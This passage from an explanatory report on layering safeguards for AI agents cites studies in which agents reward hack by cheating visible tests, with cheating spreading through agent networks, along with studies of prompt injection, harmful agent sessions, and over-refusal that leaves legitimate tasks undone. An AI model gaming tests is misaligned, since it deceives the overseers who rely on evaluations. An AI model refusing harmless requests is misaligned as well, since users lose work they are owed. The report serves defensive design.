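Cheating also depends on the environment. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. When agents knew that the experiment would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests,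 so the problem is not limited to Gray Swan's scenarios.

Choosing a model is therefore a useful design practice, but the best choice depends on which failure the developer most wants to prevent. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models cheated less. A low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests also may not carry over to a product where many agents can see each other's work.

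### How much the next safeguard adds

A second safeguard adds less the more it overlaps with the first, and Wang and colleagues' analysis of the 208 harmful sessions gives some indirect evidence about that overlap. They stopped each session just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times. They then repeated this with one change at a time, such as an added warning or a task that no longer asked for the step. They counted a change as addressing a cause of the harm if it at least halved the harm rate and a neutral note did not.

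Removing the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it, met this test in 63 sessions. Including sessions in which the agent had never seen the hazard adds only 31, for a total of 94. The other five causes add 24 more, bringing the total to 118. No change met the test in the remaining 90 sessions, or 43% of all sessions.

In 62 of the 118 sessions, at least two different changes each halved the harm. This clearly shows overlap, although the changes were edits to a single decision, not complete safeguards. A developer also couldn't remove the harmful request if it were part of what the user wanted.

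Adding safeguards from the same family may provide especially little extra protection. Arbuzov and colleagues note that fixes for model errors tend to remove one group of failures and leave the others, and that combined gains are only approximately additive. Two filters for hidden instructions will catch many of the same attacks, while a filter and a limit on database permissions will mostly prevent different failures. Pairing a filter with the permission limit is therefore likely to prevent more harm than using two filters, even if the limit does worse than the second filter on a prompt injection test.

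Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that isolated defences rarely combine into complete protection. For example, training a model not to memorise private data does not stop a search tool from retrieving documents that the user has no right to see, and restricting the search tool does not protect a password that the developer put in the system prompt. They base this argument on how these systems are designed and do not measure how much each defence adds.

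Overlap is also sometimes the reason for having a second safeguard, which can look redundant until the first one fails. Android's one potential memory-safety bug in Rust got past the language's protections, but Vander Stoep reports that a separate feature of the system's memory manager made it impossible to exploit.

A second safeguard prevents more harmful actions when the first is less reliable. Suppose a permission limit stops 90 of 100 harmful actions and a confirmation step stops 90% of the rest. The confirmation step prevents only nine more. If attackers learn to avoid some of the limit's checks, so that it stops only 60, the same confirmation step prevents 36. A team that tested only with old attacks would therefore underestimate the value of the second safeguard.

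Each added safeguard can also have side effects. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, among the risks of safety training. In Wang and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter caused a related problem by returning empty replies to the incident version of 30 replications. An empty reply prevents the harm but leaves the user's task undone. If each new safeguard blocks a few more legitimate tasks and prevents less harm than the one before, adding another will eventually make the product worse.

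The side effects can also be positive. Vander Stoep found that Android developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Separate production credentials might have a similar advantage, because an agent that can't damage the live system can work with fewer interruptions.

A developer could measure directly how much each added safeguard helps by testing every combination of a few safeguards on the same replications. Five safeguards have 32 combinations, including the one with none. Running ROGUE-AI's replications once on one model costs between $0.54 and $47, so running them with all 32 combinations would cost roughly $17 to $1,500. The developer would also have to build each safeguard into every replication. The test should record completed tasks as well as harm, and include attackers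 who know which safeguards are in place.
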